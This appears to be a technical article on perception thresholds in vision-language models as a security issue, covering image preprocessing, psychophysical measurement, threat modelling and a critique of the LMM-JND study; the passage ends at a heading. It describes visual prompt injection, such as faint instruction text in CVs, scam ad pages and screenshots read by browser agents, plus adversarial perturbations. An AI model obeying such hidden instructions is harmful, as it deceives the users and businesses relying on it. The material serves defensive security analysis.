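# Perception Limits as a Security Concern for Vision-Enabled AI Systems

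## Perception thresholds and why they matter for security

A large multimodal model (LMM) is a language model that takes images, and often video or audio, as input alongside text. Many papers call it a vision-language model (VLM). People use LMMs to read invoices, check identity documents, screen uploaded photographs and operate software from screenshots.

LMMs and people notice different changes in a picture. Some changes that are obvious to people don't affect the model's answer, while others too faint for people to see change it. A perception threshold measures this sensitivity as the smallest change of a given kind, such as a blur or a shift in brightness, that an observer detects. The idea comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive. Thresholds matter for security because whoever supplies the picture can alter it in a way that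 people detect and the model does not, or the reverse.

### How an image reaches the language model

Software first decodes the image file into a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. If the file is a JPEG, compression has already discarded some fine detail. The decoder may also drop transparency or a colour profile, in which case the grid differs from what an image viewer displays.

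By default, Anthropic's service scales down images whose long edge exceeds a maximum, which its vision guide for developers gives as 2,576 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later models and 1,568 for all others. OpenAI lets developers choose a detail level for each image. Its *Image input token and cost calculator* includes the example of a 6,000 × 6,000 pixel picture sent to GPT-5.6. At original detail, the picture makes 35,344 patches (the small squares that the model processes), which is over the limit of 30,000. At high detail, resizing reduces this to 2,500. That is 50 patches along each side instead of 188, so a pen stroke three pixels wide becomes less than one pixel wide.

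The cost can be large. Pola, in *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, ran GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro Vision, a benchmark that presents exam questions as images, and got 65.2 percent at low detail against 79.0 percent at automatic detail. (The test comes from OpenRouter, which sells access to such models.)

Preprocessing, which covers resizing and any cropping, tiling and re-encoding, means that a reviewer who opens the original file may see a different picture from the one the model receives. Preprocessing rules also change between model versions. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) reports that the first Qwen-VL, an open model from Alibaba, resized every image to 448 × 448 pixels, while Qwen2-VL and its successors let the amount of visual input vary with the image size. A threshold measured on one version therefore may not hold for the next.

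The model then cuts the resized image into patches, often of 14 × 14 pixels. This step loses no information, but the next one does, when the model turns the patches into visual tokens, the vectors passed to the language model. In Google's open model Gemma 3, an image of 896 × 896 pixels gives 4,096 patches, which are averaged with their neighbours to produce 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token then represents a square of 56 × 56 pixels, or 9,408 colour values. The averaging preserves what neighbouring patches share but weakens detail that appears in only one of them. For an image of the same size, the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025) give 1,024 tokens for Qwen2.5-VL and 784 for Qwen3-VL.

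The vision encoder is a neural network that turns each image patch into a vector, which is then converted into a token. It is commonly trained first to match pictures to captions, which favours details that captions mention, and few mention a slight loss of contrast. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared an encoder's vectors for original images with its vectors for the same images at 50 steps of contrast distortion. For the encoder InternViT-6B, the vectors at step 20 were almost as close to the originals as those at step 5, although people noticed the distortion from about step 6.

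A projector, also called a connector, then converts the encoder's vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors. In Qwen3-VL, it also merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In *Lost in Embeddings* (2025), Li, Tang and colleagues examined this conversion in three open models. They listed the images most similar to each image before and after the projector, then counted how many appeared on both lists. Roughly half did in LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about a tenth did in Qwen2.5-VL.

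Such a reordering is not always a loss. When Li and colleagues used the vectors to find matching pictures in a set of bird photographs, Qwen2.5-VL's recall within the first five results rose from 11.7 percent before the projector to 26.4 percent after it. They concede that "information loss" is a loose term for what they measure. Their other test is more useful for finding weak spots. They trained a second network to rebuild each patch's original vector from the projector's output, and found that the model was more likely to answer wrongly when the rebuilding went badly. In one photograph, LLaVA misread a number, and several of the patches that held the answer showed high loss.

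Finally, the visual tokens enter the language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL places them in the context like any other token embeddings, so a picture's content and a user's instructions arrive in one stream and in the same form. The language model can still fail to use information that the visual tokens contain. When Chen and colleagues named the distortion in their question (asking about blur, for instance, instead of differences in general), the blur level at which four models first reported a change fell by 38.4 percent on average. Because the pixels had not changed, the tokens must already have contained the evidence of blur in any model that encodes the image before using the question.

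### The just noticeable difference

The just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change in a stimulus that an observer detects at a stated rate under stated conditions. The definition needs a rate because no sharp line separates the visible from the invisible. Show someone a photograph and a slightly brighter copy a hundred times, and they will notice the difference on some trials and miss it on others. The psychometric function is the curve that relates the detection rate to the size of the change. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a work on human eyesight, uses a common form of it:

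$$P(x) = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma-\lambda}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}}$$

Here x is the stimulus strength and P(x) is the share of trials on which the observer answers "seen". α sets the curve's position along the x-axis, and β sets its steepness. The false-positive rate γ is how often the observer answers "seen" when there is no stimulus, and the lapse rate λ is how often the observer misses something obvious.

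The JND is the value of x at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. For yes-or-no questions, that rate is often 50 percent. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) used it in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, where they asked models whether an image of filtered noise contained a pattern. If the observer has to pick one of two images, guessing gives 50 percent, so researchers usually use 75 percent, halfway between chance and a perfect score. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) applies that rule to people and a trained model judging which of two charts has the stronger correlation, and finds their thresholds highly consistent. So the same measurement can work for both people and models, at least when the task is narrow.

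The test conditions matter as much as the detection rate. For people, they include the screen, the viewing distance, the room light and the time allowed. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026), people looking for a target among up to 32 items stayed nearly perfect because they took longer when the search was harder. The result could be quite different for a reviewer with two seconds per image. Calling a change "imperceptible" is therefore meaningful only alongside the conditions under which people failed to detect it. For a model, the conditions include the wording of the question. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues worded their question in 25 ways and found that the answers of some models, notably the InternVL2.5 family, shifted a good deal with the phrasing.

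A detection rate on its own can mislead, since an observer who answers "yes" to everything detects every change. Signal detection theory deals with this by counting two things. A hit is a "yes" when a change is present, and a false alarm is a "yes" when there is none. The sensitivity index combines them:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1, 98 percent about 2 and 16 percent about −1. A model that reports a difference in 98 percent of altered pairs and 50 percent of identical ones has a d′ of about 2. So does a model that reports a difference in 84 percent of altered pairs and 16 percent of identical ones. The two are equally good at telling altered pairs from identical ones, but the first answers "yes" more readily. *Signal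 Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of eyesight in mice, describes such readiness as the placement of a response criterion.

False positives are a practical worry when measuring perception thresholds in LMMs. The curve that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fitted to the models' yes-or-no answers starts at zero for zero contrast. It has no term for reports of a pattern in a blank image, so any such reports would make the threshold look lower than it is.

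### Measuring the size of a pixel change

Security researchers and image engineers describe the size of a change in different units. In attack research the usual one is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. A budget of 4/255 means that no colour value moves by more than 4 of the 255 grey levels. Image engineers prefer the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a decibel measure of the difference between two images, in which a higher figure means a closer match:

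$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values. If every value changes by exactly 4 levels, the MSE is 16 and the PSNR is about 36 dB, so any change within a budget of 4/255 has a PSNR of at least about 36 dB. For a budget of 8/255, the minimum is about 30 dB.

Neither the perturbation budget ε nor PSNR measures visibility. The budget caps the largest change to any pixel value, and PSNR averages over the whole image, so a small, crisp mark can exceed a tight budget while its PSNR stays very high. In tests by Chen and colleagues, twelve people viewing 27-inch laboratory monitors noticed a text watermark at a PSNR of about 68 dB, but noticed a change in brightness only once PSNR fell to about 28 dB. A small ε or a high PSNR therefore doesn't show that a change is invisible, which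 has to be tested with human viewers.

### What people notice and what changes the output

Whether people notice a change and whether the model reacts to it are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | The model does not react | The model reacts |
|---|---|---|
| **People do not notice** | Harmless for the task at hand | Dangerous: a hidden change steers the model |
| **People notice** | Dangerous if the change matters to the task | A reviewer can catch it, if there is one |

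A job applicant could send in a scanned CV with a line of very pale grey text on the white page. A recruiter who reads it at normal size on an office monitor sees an empty margin, but the LMM that ranks the applications reads the line and may treat it as an instruction. This attack is called visual prompt injection. An adversarial perturbation, a small image change computed to alter a model's output, also exploits the difference between what people and models can detect, but it doesn't use text.

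As an example of the opposite gap, suppose an employee photographs a restaurant receipt and changes the total from 18 to 78, using a digit that does not quite match the others. An accountant comparing the picture with the restaurant's copy would notice the change, but the LMM that does the comparison finds no difference, so the company pays the altered amount.

A model's output should sometimes stay the same when an image visibly changes. A bank, for example, wants the same amount read from a cheque whether the customer photographed it in daylight or under a kitchen lamp. The bottom-left cell is dangerous only when the change should have altered the answer, and no perception test can determine that unless the task is specified. In the bottom-right cell, the visibility of the change matters only if someone looks at the image, and in a fully automatic process nobody does.

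### Reported threshold and effect threshold

Saying that a model "reacts" to an image change can refer to either of two thresholds. The reported threshold is the smallest change the model reports when prompted to compare two images. The effect threshold is the smallest change that alters the model's answer or action, whether or not the model would report it.

A model may report a difference between two images that doesn't affect its other answers, or miss one that does. For example, it may report that one photograph of a cheque is darker than another but read the same amount from both. It may also declare two images identical but answer the same question about them differently. The second case is the concern for hidden attacks, because the reported threshold makes the model seem safer than it is. A deployed model usually receives one image, with no clean original and no request for a comparison.

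Chen and colleagues measure their threshold, the LMM-JND, by having a model compare an original image with increasingly distorted copies until it reports a difference. They also state that a change below this threshold will not affect the model's response, which implies that the effect threshold is never lower than the reporting threshold. In an experiment relevant to this claim, they compressed the images in MME, a benchmark of questions about pictures, to just below the average JPEG level at which each model had reported a difference, and counted how many answers changed.

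No answers changed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in any of the 14 subtasks, but between 2.5 and 25 percent of InternVL2.5-78B's answers changed in every subtask. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had reported hardly any JPEG damage until the compression was close to its maximum, and at that level up to 32.6 percent of its answers changed. So the statement is false for some of the models in the paper that makes it. Averaging may explain part of the failure, since thresholds differ between images and some images will have been past their own threshold at the average level. The general rule still fails, but this is a reason to measure effects image by image.

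Compression at level 46 on a scale of 100 changed InternVL's answers, while the twelve people in the laboratory noticed JPEG damage only from about level 53 on average. The comparison is rough because the people looked at different pictures, but it suggests that ordinary compression, with no attacker involved, can change a model's answers before people see anything wrong.

### From human vision to multimodal models

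Ernst Heinrich Weber established in the nineteenth century that the just noticeable difference (JND) is roughly a fixed proportion of the original stimulus, and Gustav Fechner built psychophysics on that finding in 1860. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) generalises the rule as JND(X) = kX + ΔX<sub>s</sub>, where k is the fixed proportion and ΔX<sub>s</sub> covers very weak stimuli. Image engineers applied the idea to compression, removing detail below the human threshold to make files smaller. Their datasets of human thresholds grew from 50 reference photographs in 2016 to 1,008 in 2022. *Just Noticeable Difference for Deep Machine Vision* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended the concept to image classifiers. Research on video compression for machines, including *DT-JRD* (2024) and *Multi-task Just Recognizable Difference for Video Coding for Machines*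 (2026), uses the term "just recognizable difference". In July 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the JND to large multimodal models (LMMs).

The meaning of JND changed when the term was applied to classifiers. A classifier cannot report whether it noticed a distortion, so Jin and colleagues counted a distortion as below the JND if the classifier's label stayed the same. They trained a network to add as much distortion as it could without changing the labels of four classifiers. The distorted images had an average PSNR of 9.56 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 85 grey levels per pixel value. Existing models of human vision put people's tolerance at 25 to 35 dB. LMMs can answer questions about what they see, so their threshold was again based on what they reported, as it had been for Weber's human subjects.

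Chen and colleagues write that their perception threshold, the LMM-JND, "precisely indicates the robustness of the LMM in certain scenarios", and they expect it to help explain tampering and attacks. The more general claim is that measuring perception thresholds helps to find or reduce security risk.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues added noise of equal overall strength to images in different frequency bands, from coarse patterns to fine grain, and measured how well two InternVL3 models still classified them. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands where the models had reported patterns at the lowest contrast. The reported thresholds therefore pointed to a real weakness, though the study tested only two models from one family and used random noise rather than noise optimised to fool them. Because noise did the most harm where the models were most sensitive, the easy remedy of training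 a model to see smaller differences could give an attacker more to exploit.

The main difficulty in applying perception thresholds to security is that engineers working on compression measure how much distortion a model tolerates, while attackers look for the least distortion that breaks it. Jin and colleagues draw this contrast themselves, and their results show how much the effect of a distortion can depend on its pattern. The distortion that their network produced left every label intact on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, while random noise of the same strength left only 15.55 percent of the labels unchanged. An attacker can change each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 pixel image separately, but a test with increasing blur changes them along a single path. A model's threshold on that path may therefore reveal very little about the worst pattern that someone could find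 by searching. Thresholds are more directly relevant to security for visible changes that a model misses, because the tester can measure them on the kind of change that an attacker would make, such as a patch over part of a document.

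## Deciding which threats to test for

A tester first needs a threat model, which states who might attack the system, what they can do and what they want. It narrows the testing, because the possible small changes to an image are practically endless and most would benefit nobody. Six questions help build the model, illustrated here with an insurer whose LMM checks photographs and repair bills from drivers.

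### From small changes to specific threats

Start with who supplies the image. Here the driver does, and the driver can pick the photograph, crop it, edit it or stage the damage. Research on adversarial perturbations usually allows the attacker much less. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that nearly every defence paper they surveyed used the same rules: the attacker receives an image drawn at random and may alter it only within a perturbation budget. They set out five kinds of attacker instead, from the most restricted to the least:

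- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker starts from a given image, and people must be unable to detect the change.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker starts from a given image and may change anything as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to evade a copyright detector.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that looks genuine to a person, such as a disguise that has to get past a guard as well as a camera.
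- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit anything that carries certain content, such as the advertisement in a spam email.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may submit anything at all. A thief holding a stolen phone up to a mask has nobody to deceive except the phone.

A dishonest driver needs a non-suspicious input, because a repair bill has to look like a repair bill.

How much the attacker must conceal depends on who else looks at the image, and how closely. The people watching the boxing match are on the attacker's side and will put up with a cropped picture. An insurance adjuster isn't on the attacker's side, but may open only one claim in twenty and spend ten seconds on it. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fake betting site with a plain-text instruction for AI systems in its footer.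 Any visitor could have read it, but few people read footers. The tester should therefore write down the viewing conditions, including how much time the reviewer has and whether they have an original to compare the image with.

When describing what an attacker knows, it is safer to list the specific items they have, such as the weights, the vision encoder, the preprocessing rules or the developer's instructions to the model, because the labels "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) compares published definitions and shows that one paper's black-box attacker has no substitute data, while another's has ready-trained models for the same task. One item can be enough for an attack. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) used only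 the encoder's parameters to compute patches that made robot-control models fail at their tasks in simulation. A product built on a publicly available encoder may therefore be partly exposed even if its developer keeps everything else secret.

The number of attempts can matter more than the success rate of any one of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

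$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, a driver who files three claims has about a 6 percent chance of getting at least one through, and someone who makes fifty attempts has a 64 percent chance. These estimates treat attempts as independent. Real attempts are not, since attackers learn from failures and systems block accounts, but the estimates give a sense of scale. Gilmer and colleagues drew randomly oriented lines across images of handwritten digits and submitted them to a model with the best defence then known. The median number of attempts before an error was six.

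System design can deny attackers those attempts. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first layers of Facebook's spam detector are meant to block attacks that rely on many queries, and the verdict isn't instant, so spammers can learn little from it. They also warn against measuring an attacker's effort by queries alone. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal in a hurry might prefer the method that uses more queries.

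The choice of threats also depends on what the model can do with its answer. If a checker only sorts claims, a person still makes the decision, but a checker that releases payments makes it without one. Browser agents, which operate websites for a user, can do even more because they act inside accounts where the user is already logged in.

The harm from an attack depends on the money or people at risk and on whether anyone can undo it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a bank can reverse a payment once a clerk compares the cheque's image with the amount. A photograph that has spread through a social network is much harder to remove.

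For the insurer, the answers describe a driver who has no access to the weights and can file three claims a year. The driver alters the total on a photographed repair bill so that the system pays too much, and an adjuster glances at one claim in twenty. From this description, a tester can decide what images to make, how many attempts to allow, and what counts as success.

### Five deployments compared

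The same questions give quite different threats in different deployments. The table takes the most likely attacker for each.

| Deployment | Who supplies the image | Who else looks | Harm from a wrong answer | Combination that matters more | Must the attacker hide the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Browser agent reading screenshots** | Any site, advertiser or commenter whose content is on the page | The user, briefly or not at all | The agent leaks data or spends money from the user's account | People do not notice, the model reacts | Yes if the user is watching |
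| **Medical image reader** | The hospital's scanner, so the attacker needs inside access | A radiologist, closely but perhaps hours later | Missed illness or needless treatment | People do not notice, the model reacts | Yes if the radiologist reads the same scan in time |
| **Content moderator** | The person uploading it | Nobody before publication, the audience afterwards | A prohibited image spreads | People notice, the model does not react | No, the content must stay recognisable |
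| **Document or claims checker** | The claimant | An adjuster, for some claims | The insurer pays a false claim | People notice, the model does not react | Only enough for the document to look genuine |
| **Robot or vehicle** | Anyone who can put an object in view of the camera | Bystanders, usually too late to help | Injury or damage | People notice, the model reacts | No |

The robot's entry is the combination that a reviewer could catch, but nobody reviews a robot's camera image before the arm moves.

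Moderation is also harder to classify than the table suggests. If an uploader gets a prohibited photograph past the model by adding a thick border, the tester can describe the border as a visible change that steers the model or the photograph as visible content that the model misses. Either way, the test is to alter prohibited images in ways that an audience would tolerate and count how many get through.

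The medical entries are based on reasoning about how hospitals work, not on recorded attacks. Even when nobody has tampered with a scan, a model can harm a patient by overlooking a tumour that any radiologist would see.

### Do real attackers need hidden changes?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would need to alter an input so subtly that no person could distinguish it from the original, but they could not find a compelling example. In the cases that other researchers had used as motivation, the attacker had an easier option. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over instead of computing a subtle pattern for it, which takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual model.

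The better attack often deceives the person as well as the machine. If a driver gets a traffic camera to misread a number plate, a person will review the photograph, so fake mud is a better choice. An intruder at a guarded checkpoint would rather have a good prosthetic mask than patterned glasses that fool only the camera. A cheque forger wants to fool the bank clerk too, which traditional forgery does.

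An attacker may not need to alter images, because every model gets some ordinary ones wrong. Someone with enough attempts can submit unaltered images until the model makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and note that many defences against small perturbations make it easier by lowering accuracy on ordinary images.

Computed perturbations usually rely on gradients, which show how to change each pixel value to push the output the desired way. Apruzzese and colleagues found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, that stemmed from such a method. They then examined phishing pages from a security company's commercial detector, which had been unsure about some 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. The vast majority of these were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small subset of the rest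 and found that those pages used tricks known for decades.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Unnoticed attacks don't get reported, so a database of reported incidents is a poor place to look for them. The phishing sample also consisted of pages the detector was uncertain about, which would exclude any perturbation successful enough to make it confident and wrong. The researchers acknowledge the gap in their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese as its source and reports no new search.

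Hiding an attack still matters when a person views the same image and would otherwise stop the action. People do stop attacks that automated filters miss. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every automated filter. The sample contains only reported messages, so it cannot show what share people catch. Gilmer and colleagues object to treating invisibility as a strict requirement, but they accept that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and can stay in use for longer.

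LMMs have also made some hidden attacks easier. In 2018, an attacker who wanted to steer a classifier without people noticing the change generally had to compute a perturbation. An LMM reads text, so anyone can attempt a hidden attack by typing pale grey words on a white background. The comparison between a difficult hidden attack and an easy visible one doesn't apply when the hidden attack needs only a word processor.

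The objection clearly holds for two of the five deployments, content moderators and robots. The audience for a prohibited image wants to recognise it, and nobody can intervene between a robot's camera and its arm. Xu and colleagues had a further reason for choosing visible patches, since an attacker in the physical world usually can't edit the camera's pixels.

An attacker who alters a document usually doesn't need to make the change indistinguishable from the original. An insurance adjuster who has never seen the original bill can't compare the two, so a forged total only has to look normal, which is much easier. An instruction in the bill's margin to approve the claim does have to be hidden, because an adjuster who saw it would reject the claim.

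An attacker with access to a hospital's files could swap in another patient's scan, which would mislead both the radiologist and the model reading the scan. A change hidden from the radiologist is useful only if the attacker needs the two to disagree, for instance so that the model puts an urgent scan at the back of the queue before any doctor has opened it.

That leaves the browser agent as the best example for the reply. The user sees roughly the same page as the agent, would probably stop the agent if they saw a strange instruction, and is hard to convince that the instruction is legitimate. But the attacker doesn't need to hide anything if the user isn't watching the screen.

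### Attacks outside research

Real attackers have visibly altered images for many years. Gilmer and colleagues show spam in which the sender built the whole picture from scratch to get past a filter, and they describe pirates who crop films or re-film a television screen. These attacks targeted older detectors, not LMMs.

For LMMs, the reports from 2026 mostly concern indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that a model will later read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, along with two smaller sources, and confirmed 15,387 such instructions. About 70 percent were in parts of the page that browsers never display, such as comments and metadata, so a model that works only from screenshots would never receive them.

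Low contrast was the most common way of hiding text in the displayed part of a page, with 2,397 instructions across 54 hosts. It is also one of the few techniques that could work on a screenshot, if the text is faint but not exactly the colour of its background. An exact match leaves nothing in the pixels to read. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5. Medium-grey text on white is just under that ratio, so the figure includes words that an attentive reader could make out.

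Hidden text on a web page isn't always meant to get past a human reviewer. Over half of the hidden instructions were meant to make AI systems produce garbage, and many others were requests not to reuse personal or copyrighted material. A site owner with that aim might hide the text just to keep the page tidy. Only 48 instructions promoted a job candidate. The instructions also seldom worked. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8 percent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the input kept the page's structure.

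In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a case that fits the reply much better. A scam advertisement's page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, many of them in text that visitors couldn't see. A visible plea for approval would have put off the intended buyers, who were looking at the same page. One attempt drew its text as pixels on a canvas, so software would need character recognition to read it. This is the closest example to an image-based attack in these reports. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against an ad checker in actual use.

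Google also scanned public web pages and, according to SecurityWeek, found pranks, search manipulation, attempts to deter AI agents and some malicious instructions. In a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, the researchers said they saw no significant number of advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet used the research of 2025 at scale. The scan excluded social media and pages behind a login. In July 2026, Gurucul's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described newer campaigns that imitate payment services and cryptocurrency platforms, again with instructions hidden in the page's code.

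The attacks that use images directly are researchers' demonstrations. Olejnik's *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers* describes one in which Perplexity's Comet browser extracted barely visible text from a screenshot and treated it as the user's instruction. The security firm Trail of Bits and the browser maker Brave have also published demonstrations of hidden text, and Xu and colleagues tested their robot patches in simulation. These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible under conditions the researchers chose, but not that criminals use them.

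None of these reports on web attacks contains a confirmed case of a real attacker steering an LMM with an altered photograph, scan or screenshot. This finding is narrow because Khodayari and colleagues searched page code and headers for 3,963 known phrases, which cannot detect words inside a picture, and because web scans do not cover claims sent to an insurer or medical images stored in a hospital. Insurers and hospitals would have to search their own files. An insurer could start by running character recognition on rejected and disputed claims to look for text that its adjusters missed.

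## Measuring the smallest change that people and models can detect

Once a threat model specifies the change an attacker would make, the tester needs to know how large that change must be before people notice it and before the model does. The most extensive measurement of both comes from Chen and colleagues, who in July 2025 compared 20 models with 12 people, using 21,598 original images and 489,065 altered ones. Their figures are a good first guide to where people and models differ, but several are less reliable than they appear because of how the study obtained them.

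### How the LMM-JND study finds a threshold

Most of the altered images start from the same 1,008 photographs. Chen and colleagues blurred them, darkened them, added noise, and changed their contrast and colour saturation, each in 50 steps. They compressed half of the photographs as JPEGs at 100 quality settings. They pasted flat masks, QR codes and text watermarks onto the photographs in 50 steps, and moved a virtual camera through simulated scenes one centimetre or one degree at a time. The rest came from existing collections, including 2,000 pictures with banding (visible stripes where a colour should change smoothly) and pairs of pictures that differ in an edited detail.

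To find a model's threshold for noise on one photograph, the procedure works upwards from the weakest noise:

1. The model receives the original and the copy at level 1, with a question asking whether the noise differs noticeably. It has to answer yes or no and add an analysis.
2. A language-inference model, which judges whether one statement contradicts another, compares the analysis with the answer. A "yes" followed by an explanation that the pictures are identical does not count.
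3. After a "no" or a failed check, the model receives the original again with the copy at level 2, and so on.
4. A "yes" that passes the check becomes the threshold only if the model also answers "yes" at the next two levels, which makes a window of three.

Suppose a model answers "no" up to level 6, "yes" at 7, "no" at 8 and "yes" from 9 onwards. The lone "yes" at level 7 does not meet the window requirement, so the threshold is 9. The minimum response variation is the average of these thresholds over all the photographs, and is a reported threshold rather than an effect threshold. The study gives this average for each model and each type of change.

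The 12 people instead watched an image flicker between the original and an altered version, and used a slider to find the weakest change at which they could still see the flicker. They were adults with normal or corrected eyesight, about 25 years old on average, and they worked in a laboratory with standardised lighting. Each first had to pass a quiz by setting at least 70 percent of the sliders close to the range that a group of experts had chosen.

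### Where people and models differ

The table gives the average thresholds for people and the two best models. A lower threshold means the observer noticed a weaker change. The scale runs to 100 for JPEG compression and to 50 for everything else.

| Change | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 2.24 | 7.76 | 8.69 |
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 |
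| Colour saturation | 4.18 | 9.69 | 8.93 |
| Brightness | 8.91 | 20.26 | 19.66 |
| JPEG compression | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 |
| Flat mask | 1.02 | 8.94 | 8.38 |
| QR-code watermark | 1.56 | 14.17 | 10.58 |
| Text watermark | 1.73 | 25.15 | 20.37 |
| Camera angle | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Camera distance | 1.83 | 4.83 | 3.67 |

The gap between people and models is widest for text watermarks. One level corresponds to one percentage point of opacity, so people noticed the words when they were about 2 percent opaque, while GPT-4o reported them only at about 25 percent and Gemini at about 20. These figures don't rule out attacks that hide text from people but not from the model, because the test conditions were different. People saw the watermark flash on and off, whereas a recruiter reading a CV would see static text. The models had to report a difference between two pictures, which is a different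 task from reading the words in one of them.

The study describes the noise setting as the variance, but its PSNR figures fit only if the setting is the standard deviation, the typical size of the error in grey levels. People therefore noticed noise that shifted colour values by about 2 levels out of 255, and the two models reported it at about 8.

The near-tie on blur is only weak evidence that the models detect blur as well as people do, because the weakest blur in the set already has a radius of 1. People averaged 1.24, so they noticed the blur at or near the first step on most photographs, as did GPT-4o and Gemini. People might well have noticed a blur half as strong, and the models might not have. People's result for flat masks is also limited by the lack of weaker changes in the set.

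JPEG compression is the only type of change that both models detected better than people did. On the quality scale used in image software, where 100 is the best, people noticed the damage at about 48, Gemini at 57 and GPT-4o at 60. The difference in PSNR is under 1 dB. Two InternVL2.5 models also had lower thresholds than people, so the result isn't specific to one model. It is more surprising because the flicker task should have favoured people. It would be less surprising if the models also tended to answer "yes" to undamaged images when the question mentions compression.

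The JPEG results also skew the study's summary. Chen and colleagues calculate that people's average threshold for blur, noise and similar distortions is 26.2 percent lower than the best model's. They take this fairly small gap as a sign that models are relatively strong at judging image quality. But the average mixes five 50-step scales with JPEG's 100-step scale, and the JPEG thresholds are large enough to dominate it. Without JPEG, people average 4.0, about 63 percent lower than GPT-4o's 10.8.

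A low threshold for these distortions does not guarantee that a model will spot an edit, either. SmolVLM-256M, a very small model, ranked 16th of 20 on thresholds but had the best score on MagicBrush, a collection of deliberately edited photographs. It scored only about 50 percent on pairs of similar frames with subtler differences. The researchers suggest that its unusually large image patches helped it detect the edits, but they did not test this.

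### Small changes can add up

An attacker can darken an image, shift its colours and lower its contrast at the same time, so thresholds for individual changes are useful only alongside knowledge of how the changes combine. Chen and colleagues tested this with photographs whose thresholds for brightness, colour and contrast were all above the model's average, so the model should not detect a single change at the average threshold. They applied two changes at once, each at 20% to 100% of the average threshold.

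The table shows the share of photographs on which each model noticed the pair of changes. The study's tables label the second model Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the discussion of the same results calls it Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it is unclear which model produced them.

| Level of each change | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, brightness and colour | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, brightness and contrast | Gemini, brightness and colour | Gemini, brightness and contrast |
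|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0% | 0% | 2% | 57% |
| Three fifths | 6% | 0% | 28% | 69% |
| Full | 54% | 79% | 79% | 90% |

When both changes were at the full level, the models noticed most of the combinations, although each change alone should have gone unnoticed. Measuring one kind of change at a time is therefore not enough to define a safe region. The researchers still conclude that models, much like people, tolerate distortions below the threshold. This fits Qwen's results for weak combinations, but not the bottom row of the table or most of Gemini's results.

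Another test stacked changes on images that were already distorted, starting from a model's second threshold instead of a clean photograph. Qwen noticed fewer than 1 percent of the combinations, even at full strength, and Gemini noticed 29 percent with colour and 36 percent with contrast. A model may therefore be less likely to notice extra changes in a poor image than in a good one.

One of Gemini's results looks suspicious. With brightness at a fifth of the average level, its detection rate for the combinations was 57 percent whether contrast was at a fifth or at four fifths. If the model were detecting the contrast change, the rate should have risen when that change was four times as strong. A model that answers "yes" to more than half of such questions, whatever the pictures show, would produce a flat rate like this.

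### Why a threshold needs identical pairs

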